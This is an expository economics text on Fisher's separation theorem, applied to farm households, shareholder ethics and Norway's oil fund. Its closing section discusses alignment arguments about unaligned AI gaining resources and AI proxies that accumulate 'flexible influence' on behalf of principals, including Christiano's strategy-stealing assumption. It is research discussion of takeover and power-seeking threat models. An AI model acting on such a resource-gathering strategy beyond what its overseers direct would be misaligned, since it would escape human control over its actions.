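If there is no labor market, the farm can use only the family's own labor, so *L* = *T* − ℓ. The family works until another day in the field is worth no more to it than another free day. The value of a day at that point is the family's shadow price of time, which takes the place of the wage but depends on how many workers the family has, how many people it feeds and how much its members dislike the work.

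Suppose *L* days of labor produce a crop worth 120√*L* dollars, and the wage is $6 a day. The most profitable amount of labor is then 100 days, which produces a crop worth $1,200 and a profit of $600. The table compares four families with identical farms. Three have the logarithmic preferences of the earlier examples, with equal weight on consumption and free time. The fourth has more children to feed and gives consumption a weight of 0.6.

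| Family | Days available | Days the family works, with a market | Days the farm uses, with a market | Days the farm uses, no market | Shadow price of a day, no market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 150 | 25 | 100 | 50 | $8.49 |
| Medium | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 | $6.00 |
| Medium, more children | 300 | 140 | 100 | 129 | $5.29 |
| Large | 450 | 175 | 100 | 150 | $4.90 |

With a labor market, the small family hires workers for 75 days and the large family works 75 days for others, but all four farms use 100 days of labor. Without that market, a manager would need to know the family's size and preferences.

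The missing market also changes how farms respond to prices. If the crop's price rises by 10%, a farm that can hire labor uses 121 days instead of 100. Without a labor market, none of these four families works more than before. Each day in the field pays better, but the family is richer and wants more free time, and with these preferences the two effects cancel out. Singh and colleagues point out that production could even fall when the price rises.

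Many families face something in between, because hired workers need supervision and working elsewhere means traveling. Suppose hired labor costs $8 a day in total and outside work brings in only $5. The small family then hires a little labor, and its farm uses 56 days. The large family does a little outside work, and its farm uses 144 days. The two medium families neither hire nor work elsewhere, so their farms still use 100 and 129 days. Hirshleifer's unequal interest rates had the same effect on borrowers, lenders and people who did neither. The families still agree on part of the plan, since they all want between 56 and 144 days of work done.

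A difference in quality between hired and family labor does not by itself prevent separation. If a hired worker gets three-quarters as much done as a family member and costs three-quarters as much, a given amount of work costs the same from either.

### When another market can stand in

Each family without a labor market also had to farm its own land. Suppose instead that every family owns one hectare and can rent land in or out, and that doubling both land and labor doubles the crop. At a rent of $600 per hectare, the small family rents out three-quarters of its land and works 25 days on the rest. The large family rents that land and works 175 days on its 1.75 hectares.

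Families can't trade labor, but they can now transfer land to those with the labor to work it. Every hectare gets 100 days of labor, the small family consumes $750, and the large one consumes $1,650, all the same as with a labor market.

Renting land works only if other markets support it. Singh and colleagues note that where nobody rents out draft animals, a family without its own may be unable to farm more land. A family that must pay rent before the harvest may also need a loan. So one missing market does not necessarily break the separation, but several together usually do, because each can block the workaround for another.

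Families also find substitutes outside ordinary markets. A landlord and a tenant may share the harvest, and with it the risk, and relatives may lend money or help after a bad year. LaFave and Thomas (2014) therefore warn in *Farms, Families, and Markets* that families can behave as if markets were complete when they aren't.

### Does family size predict farm labor?

Benjamin (1992), in *Household Composition, Labor Markets, and Labor Demand*, turned the model into a simple test. If a farm can hire and sell labor freely, then among farms with similar land and prices, the number of people in the family shouldn't predict how much labor the farm uses. In its usual form, the test estimates

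ln *L* = *α* + *βN* + *γX* + *e*

where *N* describes who lives in the household, *X* covers the land and other features of the farm, and *e* is everything else. Separation implies that *β* is zero. Using data on farm households in rural Java, Benjamin could not reject this, and his result held up under several versions of the labor equation. Mark Pitt and Mark Rosenzweig had reached a similar conclusion about Indonesia in 1986.

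Comparing different families can mislead, because better land may both support a larger family and need more labor, even if the labor market works perfectly. LaFave and Thomas instead followed 4,452 farm households in Central Java through 11 rounds of interviews between 2002 and 2007, so they could check whether a farm's use of labor changed when its household did. They also allowed for anything that affected a whole community in a given season, such as the weather or local wages.

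LaFave and Thomas firmly rejected separation. The average farm used 72 days of labor in a four-month season, and an extra man of working age in the household added about 10 to 18 days. A complete lack of workers to hire can't explain this, since 90% of the farms hired some. A rejection is much less surprising in a study they cite of Chinese farms, which hired only 4 of the 442 days of labor they used each year.

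A son might come home because the farm is having a good season, in which case the extra work would explain the larger household. So LaFave and Thomas also looked only at households in which nobody was born, died or moved during the study. The composition of these households changed only as people aged, as when a boy of 19 turned 20. It still predicted farm labor. It also predicted labor for harvesting, where hired workers are fairly easy to supervise, so the difficulty of supervision probably isn't the main explanation.

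The labor market seems to work in part. If it worked perfectly, an extra man in the household would add no labor to the family farm. The averages in LaFave and Thomas's 2014 draft imply that each male aged 15 or over worked about 28 days a season on the farm, so the 10 to 18 days that an extra man adds are well below what one might expect if he had nowhere else to work.

The evidence on children is less clear. In the example, the family with more children to feed worked more. In Java, an extra boy under 15 made almost no difference to farm labor, and an extra girl reduced it by about 4%. Children may make a family want more income but also take up adults' time, and the test can't separate these effects. It is therefore stronger evidence that farm labor depends on how many workers a family has than that it depends on what the family wants.

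### Why the Javanese studies disagree

Java's labor markets probably did not get worse between 1980, when Benjamin's data were collected, and 2002, since hired labor had become more common. LaFave and Thomas think the difference comes from the data. In Benjamin's survey, household heads had to recall how many days of paid and unpaid labor the farm had used over the past year. The average rice farm reported 78 days of hired labor and only 26 days of family labor, which is about one person working one day every two weeks.

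Other evidence suggests that families worked far more than this. In another part of the same survey, people reported their hours for the past week, which imply 200 to 250 days of work a year in family businesses. Gillian Hart, who studied rice farmers in Central Java in the 1970s, estimated about 202 days a year on the family farm. The households in LaFave and Thomas's data, where each member reported their own work, averaged more than 160 days. If Benjamin's survey missed most of the family labor, it could easily have missed the effect of family size too.

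LaFave and Thomas checked this by reweighting their data to match the low average in Benjamin's. When they used his way of describing the household and compared each farm with itself over time, they could no longer reject separation. But they could still reject it when they compared different farms, as Benjamin had done. The low figures are therefore a plausible explanation for his result, but the check doesn't fully reproduce it. The matter may never be settled, because Statistics Indonesia no longer has the original farm data and LaFave and Thomas could not find another copy.

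Their own result has been checked by two teams working from the original data and code, according to FORRT's *Farms, Families, and Markets*, an entry in a catalog of attempts to repeat published research. One team reproduced all five claims it examined. This makes a calculation error less likely, but it doesn't test whether the result holds elsewhere.

Dillon and Barrett (2017), in *Agricultural factor markets in Sub-Saharan Africa*, ran the test in five countries and strongly rejected separation. A family with 10% more working-age members used about 3% to 5% more labor on its farm. In the four-family example, this figure is zero with a perfect labor market and 10% with none, so these countries fall in between. The failures were unrelated to the distance to roads or large towns. Kee-Tui, Josephson and Michler, in *Farmer Family Firms and Missing Markets*, also found incomplete markets among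 rice farmers in the Philippines, using data from 1970 to 2016.

Separation may still roughly hold for some families. Among the 15% of Javanese households that spent the most per person, LaFave and Thomas found no significant link between the family's makeup and the amount of labor used on its farm. They were cautious about this result because the group's estimates were imprecise and some were about as large as those for middle-income households.

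A newer test is based on what families buy. If separation holds, a rise in the price of fertilizer affects a family's spending only by reducing the farm's profit. A family that loses $50 this way should cut back on the same things as a family that loses $50 of any other income. LaFave, Peet and Thomas (2025), in *Farm Profits, Prices and Household Behavior*, applied this test in rural Indonesia. They rejected separation for small farmers but not for larger ones, so an adviser to a large farm there might reasonably start from profit alone.

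### Irrigation in Rwanda

Jones, Kondylis and colleagues (2022), in *Factor Market Failures and the Adoption of Irrigation in Rwanda*, studied an investment that farmers could make almost for free. The government had built canals along three hillsides, and farmers below them could take water without charge. The water let them grow vegetables such as eggplants and cabbages in the dry season. Yet four years after the canals opened, farmers irrigated only 30% of the plots with access to water.

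Water runs through the canals by gravity, so each canal has to follow a gentle slope along the hillside and can irrigate only the plots below it. Plots just above and just below a canal are otherwise much alike. Jones and colleagues compared plots within 50 meters of the canal at two of the sites. They estimated that irrigation raised a plot's annual cash profit by 43% to 62%. But cash profit leaves out the family's own labor, which was the main cost. With that labor valued at the market wage, the estimated effect on profit was between −9% and +2%.

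The choice of crop also depends on the value of family labor. The table gives the average profit per hectare for a season, in thousands of Rwandan francs, at three values of a day of family labor. The median wage was 800 francs a day, or about a dollar.

| Value of a day of family labor | Staples | Bananas | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 francs | 256 | 241 | **491** |
| 480 francs | 118 | 191 | **281** |
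| 800 francs | 26 | **158** | 141 |

On these averages, vegetables are the better crop for a family that values a day at less than about 750 francs, and bananas are better for a family that values it at more. Fisher's landowner also changed plans when a price changed, but the interest rate was the same for every owner. The value of a day can differ between neighbors. (The plots differ too, so the averages are only a rough guide to what any one farm would earn.)

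Families might also have ignored the water because their land was unsuitable. To rule this out, Jones and colleagues looked at farmers' other plots. If markets were complete, a farmer would irrigate every plot where it was profitable, and gaining water on one plot wouldn't affect the others. But when access to water led farmers to irrigate one plot, their chance of irrigating a second fell by 64 to 70 percentage points, so similar plots were treated differently because of what else their owners had to look after.

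This pattern requires at least two market failures. If families could rent out land freely, those without time to irrigate a second plot would rent it to someone who had the time. Access to water did lead commercial farmers to rent another 6% to 9% of plots, but owners still farmed most of the land themselves.

The other failure could have been in labor, credit or insurance. Richer families cut back more on their second plots than average families did, although they should have cut back less if money were the obstacle. Families with two extra members cut back 37% to 78% less than average families. In the researchers' model, only a failure in the labor market can produce both patterns. Richer families have the money for seeds but put a higher value on their time, and larger families have more people to do the work.

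The researchers also gave randomly chosen farmers free kits with everything they needed to grow vegetables except labor. The kits did not affect whether farmers grew vegetables, so a lack of cash, fear of losing money on seeds or unfamiliarity with the crops is unlikely to be the main explanation.

### Time, earnings and relationships

Most people outside farming also care about things they can't buy or sell, but often this doesn't affect their investments. Suppose a shareholder in a large company wants more friends, which no market sells. The shareholder should still want the company to be worth as much as possible, because its plans don't affect how many friends they have. The fourth condition in the opening section is therefore stricter than it needs to be. Owners can value things that have no market price, as long as the investment neither uses nor provides them.

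Many personal investments use the owner's time. Suppose a café would earn $30,000 a year before paying for the 1,500 hours needed to manage it. That is $20 for each hour of management, so someone who values an hour at $15 should open the café, and someone who values it at $30 should not. If an equally good manager would do the job for $18 an hour, both should open it, since it would make $3,000 a year without any of the owner's time. At $25 an hour, hiring the manager would lose $7,500 a year, and the decision would again depend on how much the owner values their time. Hiring a manager makes the decision the same for every owner only if the manager charges less than $20 an hour.

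The market wage may be a poor guide even for someone who has a job. In a chapter of Singh and colleagues' book, Ramon Lopez studied Canadian farmers and allowed for the possibility that people prefer working for themselves to working for others. He estimated that a 10% rise in wages on and off the farm would increase total work by only 0.4%, compared with 1.9% if he assumed separation. The editors could not tell how much of the difference came from imprecise estimates. The market wage may be even less useful for children's work. *The Shadow Wage of Child Labor*, a study of Nepal, argues that adult wages are the wrong way to value children's work on family farms, because outside employers usually pay children less.

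Future earnings are also hard to trade. Suppose a course costs $30,000 and raises a person's pay by $3 an hour for ten years. At 5% interest, the raise has a present value of about $46,000 for someone who will work 2,000 hours a year and about $12,000 for someone who will work 500. Both can borrow at the market rate, but only the first should take the course. If the course were a machine, the second person could buy it and rent it out for the other 1,500 hours. A person can rent out a skill only by working the hours themselves, so an adviser has to ask how much the person wants to work.

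Relationships raise the same problem with fewer substitutes. *Household Models*, a textbook chapter, credits the economist Gary Becker with a theory in which people want things they make at home from purchased goods and their own time, such as a family meal. Suppose a job in another city pays $20,000 a year more but means leaving an elderly parent behind. Some of the money could pay for a caregiver to cook and clean. If the parent and child wanted nothing more from each other's company than that help, the adviser could simply subtract the caregiver's price from the raise. Otherwise the adviser has to ask what the time together is worth, and the child may not know until after the move.

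Time with other people is also hard to move from one year to another. Fisher's landowner could lend the mine's early income and spend it ten years later. A parent who works through a child's first five years can save the wages but can't spend that time with the child later. For that parent, earning as much as possible first and deciding how to use the money later may be the wrong plan, even if it produces the most wealth.

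## Owners who care how the money is made, 1970 to 2026

Money can pay for planting trees or cancer research, though it can't buy back a child's first years. An owner who cares about causes that money can fund may still want a company to earn as much as possible, and then give away the proceeds. In his 1970 textbook *Investment, Interest, and Capital*, Hirshleifer called Fisher's principle the Separation Theorem. He wrote that, given perfect competition and complete markets, wealth should be the only test of a production decision. The economics website Econlib quotes the passage and applies it to corporate charity.

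Its example comes from the investor Kevin O'Leary, who imagined a company whose chief executive decides to give $100 million to a charity. O'Leary's family supports other charities, so he would rather have his share of the money and choose for himself. If the company paid the $100 million to its owners instead, someone with 1% of the shares could keep their $1 million or give it to any cause, including the chief executive's charity. But one reader of the article noted that if the government taxes dividends, less money may reach the charity through the owners than through the company.

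The American economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for this view in the *New York Times Magazine*, also in 1970. He argued that an executive works for the owners and should run the business as they wish, which will "generally" mean making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. His main example of an exception was a corporation that its owners set up for charity. Friedman's argument is therefore based on what the owners want, and he assumes that this is usually profit.

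### Harm that owners can't undo

Oliver Hart, who had studied shareholder unanimity in the 1970s, returned to the subject with the economist Luigi Zingales. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they accept that managers should do what the owners want, and they agree with Friedman about charity. But they point out that many people pay extra to avoid doing harm, for instance by buying an electric car or free-range chicken. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 worth of pollution would presumably want a company they own to do the same.

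Dividends are a good way to pursue such aims only if the owners can undo what the company did. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. An owner could donate the profits to a gun-control campaign, but not selling the magazines might be more effective. They also doubt that the effects of an oil well can always be reversed.

Suppose a factory can make an extra $100 by dumping waste in a river, and cleaning the river afterwards would cost $500.

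| | Owners' money | River |
|---|---|---|
| Don't dump | $0 | Clean |
| Dump and keep the money | $100 | Dirty |
| Dump, then clean up | −$400 | Clean |

If the factory has a single owner, the manager should dump the waste if the owner doesn't care about the river, but not if the owner would give up more than $100 for a clean one. The manager therefore has to know what the owner cares about.

If the cleanup cost only $60, dumping and then cleaning up would leave the owner with a clean river and $40. Both kinds of owner would then want the factory to dump, so the manager wouldn't need to ask. Friedman's division of labor works when an owner can repair the harm for no more than the company would lose by avoiding it.

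If there are many owners, each must also be able to repair a small part of the damage. Suppose 100 people own the factory equally, so each receives $1 from the dumping. An owner can act alone if cleaning up a hundredth of the waste costs 60 cents, but not if the only option is to clean up all of it for $60.

Friedman's supporters reply that governments should deal with such harm. If the government charged the factory $500 for dumping, nobody would gain from dumping and the owners would agree again. Hart and Zingales are less confident in governments. They also think some rules would be very hard to write, such as one requiring companies to treat their workers with dignity.

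In their model, owners differ in how much weight they put on harm to other people. An owner votes for the clean option if

*π*(clean) > *π*(dirty) − *λd*

Here *π* is the company's profit, *d* is the damage in dollars, and *λ* is the owner's weight on that damage, from 0 to 1. Suppose the company can make $150 and cause $60 of damage, or make $100 and cause none. Avoiding the damage costs $50 of profit, so an owner votes for it only if *λ* is above 50/60, or five-sixths. If the damage from the factory's waste is $500, a weight above one-fifth is enough. The size of the owner's stake cancels out, so owners with the same *λ* vote the same way whether they hold 1% or 60%.

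A company that gives up $60 of profit to prevent $60 of damage is doing much the same as giving to charity. An owner would need a weight above 1 to vote for that, so no owner in the model does. The model therefore reproduces Friedman's conclusion about charity.

### Takeovers and votes

Hart and Zingales assume that people take harm into account only when they feel responsible for it. They cite an experiment in which 10% to 25% of households didn't answer the door after a warning that the visitor might be a fundraiser. Such people might vote against pollution if asked, but otherwise happily hold a polluter's shares.

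This makes clean companies vulnerable to takeovers. Suppose a company is worth $100 if it stays clean and $150 if it pollutes. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for all the shares, promises to buy whatever people will sell, and plans to force out any remaining owners at $110 after gaining control. A small shareholder who expects the bid to fail should sell and buy the shares back at $100. One who expects it to succeed should also sell, to get $120 instead of $110. No small shareholder's choice decides the outcome, so even those who would have voted against pollution hardly feel responsible and sell, a result Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift."

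There is no similar drift in the other direction. A bidder who wanted to clean up a polluting company would have to pay $150 for it, and it would be worth $100 after the cleanup.

American courts and takeover defenses have since made such bids difficult. But directors may still put profit first because they believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires it. Martin Shkreli gave this reason for not lowering the price of Daraprim, a drug whose price he had raised fifty-fold.

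Competition can make owners more willing to avoid polluting. Suppose a company can make 10 units at $4 each by polluting or at $6 each without polluting. If the price is $8, avoiding pollution costs the owners $20 of profit. If competition pushes the price down to $5, clean production would lose money, so the owners would do better to close than to produce cleanly, and closing costs them only $10 of profit. But closing may do no good if a rival would take over the business and pollute just as much.

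Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on such questions. In their model, the company stays clean if more than half the votes come from owners who put enough weight on the damage. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* adds that holding a vote does no harm where shareholders care only about profit, because they will vote against any proposal that reduces it. But a vote doesn't create unanimity. If 60% of the owners vote to stop the factory from dumping, the other 40% lose money they would rather have had.

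American rules long kept many such questions off the ballot. In 1951 a federal court let Greyhound exclude a shareholder's proposal to desegregate its buses. Regulators began to allow votes on some major public policy questions in the late 1970s. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales describe a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues. Some of that pressure is for changes that may reduce a company's market value, which is hard to explain if shareholders want only money.

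Many people own shares through funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf. Some large American managers, including BlackRock and Vanguard, now let investors in certain funds choose among several voting policies. Two investors in the same fund can then vote differently, so the manager doesn't have to guess what they want, although each company they own still has to settle on one policy.

### Why avoiding a company's shares may change nothing

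Owners who dislike what a company does can also refuse to hold its shares. Arnold (2023), in *On the neutrality of socially responsible investing*, cites an estimate that investors had $35.3 trillion in socially responsible investments at the start of 2020, about 36% of all professionally managed assets. Arnold proved that, in complete markets, even this much socially responsible investing may have no effect on companies' investments.

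Suppose the earlier share, which sells for $85 and pays $150 in a boom and $50 in a slump, is in an oil company. An investor who objects to oil sells her share and uses the $85 to buy 150 boom dollars and 50 slump dollars. Another investor, who has no objection, buys the share and sells her those dollars. Both will have exactly as much to spend next year as before.

The share price stays at $85. If it fell to $80, the second investor could buy more shares, sell the matching boom and slump dollars for $85, and keep the difference. So the oil company can raise money on the same terms and drills the same wells. The price holds because the first investor objects only to the share and can get its payments elsewhere, whereas a mission hedger wants the payments themselves.

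Arnold's theorem assumes that investors can produce any pattern of payments using only securities they have no ethical feelings about, and that some investors have no ethical concerns about any company. It also assumes that what people own does not change which goods they prefer to consume, and that companies maximize their value to shareholders.

If markets are incomplete and no other securities pay what the oil company's shares pay, investors who avoid the shares can make it more expensive for the company to raise money. The remaining investors have to bear more of the company's risk and may pay less for its shares. But avoiding the shares has no effect, even in incomplete markets, if there is another company that nobody objects to and whose output rises and falls exactly with the oil company's.

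Arnold gives two other exceptions. The concerns that lead people to avoid oil shares may also lead them to buy less gasoline, which does reduce the oil company's sales. Existing owners may make the company give up some profit, although Arnold notes that this could again attract a takeover.

The evidence on whether such investing works is mixed. Arnold cites a study that found the events leading to the American Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986 did not hurt South Africa's stock market. Other studies have found higher returns on tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares, as one would expect if investors avoiding these shares had pushed their prices down.

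The theorem means that a manager may learn nothing about the owners' ethics from the share price, and would have to ask them to find out. Half of all investors could object to what the company does, and its shares could still sell for $85.

### Owners who are customers or own rival companies

Owners who care only about their own consumption may also want a company to earn less than the maximum profit if it is large enough to move prices. Hart and Zingales cite an example from the economist Joseph Farrell, in which a General Motors shareholder who is about to buy a car may want the company to charge less. A shareholder who works there may want it to pay higher wages.

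Suppose a town's only power company spends $20 on each unit of electricity, and every household buys 100 − *p* units a year at a price of *p* dollars. The most profitable price is $60, at which each household buys 40 units a year and the company makes $1,600 a year per household. An owner who lives elsewhere wants the company to charge that price.

If the households own the company equally, each gets back the $1,600 as profit. Each household also values its electricity at $800 more than it pays, for a total gain of $2,400. At a price of $20 the company makes no profit, but each household values its electricity at $3,200 more than it pays, so the households want that price. A household with twice an equal share would want about $47, since it gets more of the profit but uses no more electricity. If the company were a price-taker, all its owners could want the highest profit.

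Shareholders can also disagree because some of them own shares in competing companies. Suppose an airline could gain $10 million by cutting its fares on a route, but a rival would lose $30 million. Someone who owns shares only in the first airline would want the cut, but someone with equal stakes in both wouldn't. Most people with a diversified fund own a little of each.

One advantage Hart and Zingales see in managers maximizing the combined value of such a portfolio is that companies would avoid some failures of coordination. The danger is that companies could keep prices high without making an agreement that competition authorities could challenge.

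Economists disagree about whether companies compete less when they share owners. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found that American airfares rose on routes where competing airlines came to share more of their owners. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone later attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, rather than to who owned the airlines. It is also unclear how a fund with small stakes in thousands of companies would persuade managers to keep fares high.

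### Norway's oil fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global owns shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, according to the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) article *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the central bank that runs the fund, describes its task as earning returns for current and future generations of Norwegians. Nobody can ask future generations what they will want the money for, so financial return is a natural goal.

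Norway's Parliament unanimously gave the fund two equally important ethical objectives, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). One is to earn returns and protect the fund's value, and the other is to avoid companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. For about twenty years, an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies, and the fund published a list of those it excluded. The fund also avoided whole categories of products, such as tobacco and certain weapons.

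These exclusions have cost the fund fairly little so far. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, quotes the manager's estimate that excluding companies for their products reduced the return on the fund's benchmark share index by 0.04 percentage points a year, or about 3.5 points in total. That is $4 a year for every $10,000 invested, or $400 million a year for a fund with $1 trillion in shares. IPE also reported that product exclusions cost nearly 1.9 points in total between 2006 and 2016, but that excluding companies for their conduct, mainly mining companies, made up for part of this.

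Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025) found in *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* that the shares of excluded companies earned about 5% a year more than standard measures of risk would predict. Excluding these companies can still cost the fund little if they are a small part of the market. At that premium, for example, leaving out 1% of an index would cost 0.05 percentage points of return a year.

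The researchers found no evidence that the fund caused this premium. It owned 1.5% of a company's shares on average, and its sales didn't push prices down permanently, as one would expect if other investors took the opposite side, as in Arnold's theorem. But the theorem doesn't predict a premium of 5%, and many other investors probably avoided the same companies. Companies that the fund later allowed back had a premium of 5.6% before the change and close to zero afterwards.

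If the premium reflects these companies' cost of capital, they had a strong reason to change. Yet the fund had reversed only 14% of its exclusions, which Berle and colleagues call a puzzle. Changing the business may have cost most of the companies more than it would have saved.

In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, on the advice of the Council on Ethics, because the Israeli army had used the company's bulldozers in its war in Gaza. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that the same reasoning would force the fund to sell up to $230 billion of technology shares, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). That was about 11% of the fund, so the small cost of past exclusions is a poor guide to the cost of such a sale. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, told Bloomberg that those shares had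 never been at risk (*Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says*, 2025).

Parliament asked for a review on November 4, 2025. Three days later the government appointed a committee and issued temporary guidelines. The Council on Ethics could still investigate companies but could no longer recommend excluding them, and the central bank stopped deciding on new exclusions. The bank could still talk to companies, vote its shares and sell them under its ordinary investment mandate.

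The committee delivered its report on October 15, 2026 (Norwegian government, *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland*, 2026). It proposed that the central bank should usually try to change a company's behavior before excluding it. The council would keep assessing companies, but the bank alone would decide what to do about them. The fund would also be allowed to buy shares in nuclear weapons makers based in the United States, Britain and France, which are allied with Norway and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as nuclear powers.

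In the Norwegian news article *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, Tveitdal (2026) reported that financial concerns could sometimes outweigh ethical ones under a committee's proposals for Norway's oil fund. The committee thought extensive exclusions might limit the fund's opportunities and reduce its long-term return. It would keep the existing climate rules, under which the fund has excluded more than 70 companies for using or producing coal but only four for their greenhouse gas emissions.

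News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reports that Norway's parties disagreed immediately. A Green politician called investment in nuclear weapons "completely crazy," and the Socialist Left and the Liberals also objected. The right-wing Progress Party welcomed the change, arguing that the fund exists to secure the welfare of children and grandchildren and shouldn't be a tool of foreign policy. The governing Labour Party was divided. The government planned a public hearing before making its own proposal.

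## The argument that an AI can gather resources first and ask later, 2012 to 2026

Norway's oil fund invests partly for people who are not yet born. Some alignment researchers hope AI proxies could likewise gather resources for people who don't yet know what they want.

These researchers don't appear to cite Fisher. Christiano came closest to making the comparison with the separation theorem in a 2021 debate with the researcher Andrew Critch, when they argued about what would happen to the shareholders of companies run by AI.

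### Expanding first and building later

The researcher Carl Shulman gave an early version of the argument in 2012, using an example in which two civilizations begin to colonize an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can expand at almost full speed if they wait to build until they have reached the most distant galaxies within range. That would keep the Locusts from taking nearly everything.

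Each civilization would send out self-copying probes carrying AI systems with enormous stores of technical data. Shulman thought that adding instructions to create good lives might increase the data by one part in a billion and slow the probes by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind by the time the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years. The instructions could tell the probes to obey later orders from behind the frontier instead of describing a good life, so the civilization could launch first and work out what it wanted afterwards.

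Such a small difference in speed matters little only because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach. If there were endless galaxies to reach, the faster side would eventually surround the slower one. The economist Robin Hanson, who had studied such races, agreed that the plan could work but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

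Fisher's landowner doesn't need to be patient, because he can borrow against the mine to consume early. The Eudaimonians have nobody to borrow from, so if they wanted happy lives soon, they would have to stop expanding to create them, and would fall behind. Shulman's argument therefore works without a loan market, but only for owners who are willing to wait.

### Copying rivals

In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor considered how an AI could gain power for a user whose beliefs it doesn't know. In her example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people disagree about which. Some solar panels absorb green light and others absorb blue. If 60% of the panels people buy absorb green light, the AI spends 60% of its user's budget on those and 40% on the others.

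Suppose people spend $1,000 on panels in total, including this user's $10. Spending $6 on green-absorbing panels and $4 on blue-absorbing ones gives the user 1% of the energy under either sun. If the AI spent the whole $10 on green-absorbing panels, the user would have about 1.7% of the energy under a green sun and none under a blue one. Taylor accepted that a user with definite beliefs could do better than the 60/40 mix. But copying everyone else at least keeps the user's share from falling. She thought the same method would work when an AI doesn't know how much its user cares about the distant future, or which parts of the universe the user would most like to settle.

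This is similar to holding Tobin's fund of every risky security, and it has the same weakness. The user keeps a constant share of the energy but may need much more of it under one sun than under the other, just as the charity for unemployed people needs more money in a slump.

Taylor later proved a theorem about groups that compete for a fixed total. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, each player chooses an action, and rules that treat all players alike divide the total among them. A coalition that contains at least a fraction

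(*k* − 1) / *k*

of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1, can secure at least that fraction of the total on average, provided it knows how the other players choose their actions.

For the proof, suppose that 990 of 1,000 players form a coalition against the other ten. The coalition splits into 99 teams of ten, and each team independently chooses its actions the same way the rivals do. The rules are the same for all 100 teams, so each team expects 1% of the total and the coalition expects 99%.

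A commenter showed that Taylor's guarantee can't be improved in general. In some games, a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players can get no more than half the total. Minorities have no guarantee. Taylor described a game in which everyone who chooses the majority's action shares the prize. If a majority coalition picks one of 1,000 actions at random, each outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of matching it.

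She was less sure how to apply the theorem to the real world, where the best way to gain resources depends on where someone starts. Someone who lives inland can't directly copy a rival who owns a harbor and gets rich by charging ships. They would have to work out what the rival would do inland.

### Flexible influence

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, used Taylor's result to consider a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans want about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. They can expect to get it if, for any strategy the AI could use, a similar-sized group of humans could use a counterpart that gives them as much flexible influence. Christiano calls influence "flexible" if people can decide later what to do with it.

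The name "strategy-stealing assumption" comes from game theory, where a player in a symmetric game can use whatever strategy the opponent would have used, without having to spy on them. If an unaligned AI can make money by trading shares, an aligned one can trade the same way and put the money in its principal's account. Christiano thinks the assumption is more plausible for large groups than for small ones. For example, someone might gain influence by working mainly with people who share their values, which a majority can copy more easily than a minority.

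He doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it close enough to the truth to reason with, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He is most worried that people will learn to build capable AI systems without learning to align them. If every capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. In Fisher's terms, the AI would be a manager pursuing goals other than the owners'.

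| In Fisher's theorem | In the AI argument | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | AI proxy | Christiano and Critch discuss AI systems that run companies |
| Owner | Principal | They also discuss these companies' shareholders |
| Production decision | How to gain resources | Christiano separates investment from the use of the proceeds |
| Present value | Flexible influence | Inference |
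| Later consumption | Whatever the principal decides to do after reflection | Inference |

The match between present value and flexible influence is the weakest. Market prices let Fisher's landowner compare a mine with a forest in dollars. Flexible influence has no market price, so an AI choosing between a harbor and a good reputation would have to judge which is likely to be more useful. Influence is also relative. If everyone's wealth doubles, each of Fisher's owners can consume twice as much, but nobody's share of influence over the future grows.

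*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives some support for separating the manager's job from the owner's. It concludes that a principal should hand every decision to an AI only if their values are almost identical and the principal completely trusts the AI's beliefs. Handing over one type of problem can make sense even if the AI is moderately misaligned, as long as it is sufficiently more knowledgeable or capable than the principal. Choosing a firm's investments is a fairly narrow job of this kind, but gathering flexible influence is much broader, because it could include running companies and fighting wars.

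### What can an AI do without knowing the goal?

The researcher Wei Dai questioned the assumption in an exchange below Christiano's essay. An unaligned AI can plan backwards from its goal, and Dai asked how a proxy could do the same if its user hadn't yet chosen a goal. Christiano replied that the proxy would look for a strategy that was good for the user. Even if it understood nothing about the user, it should do no worse than if it followed a strategy that was "instrumentally useful for a variety of long-term goals."

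In his business example, the user tells the AI to make money and to make sure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than telling it to start a car company because car companies are profitable. Fisher's owners could give their manager much the same instruction.

Dai asked what would happen if the user didn't realize that something was valuable, such as a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano answered that users only need to expect that the resources other agents are gathering will be more useful than their own. Users would then judge that the AI could serve them better by doing what those agents were doing.

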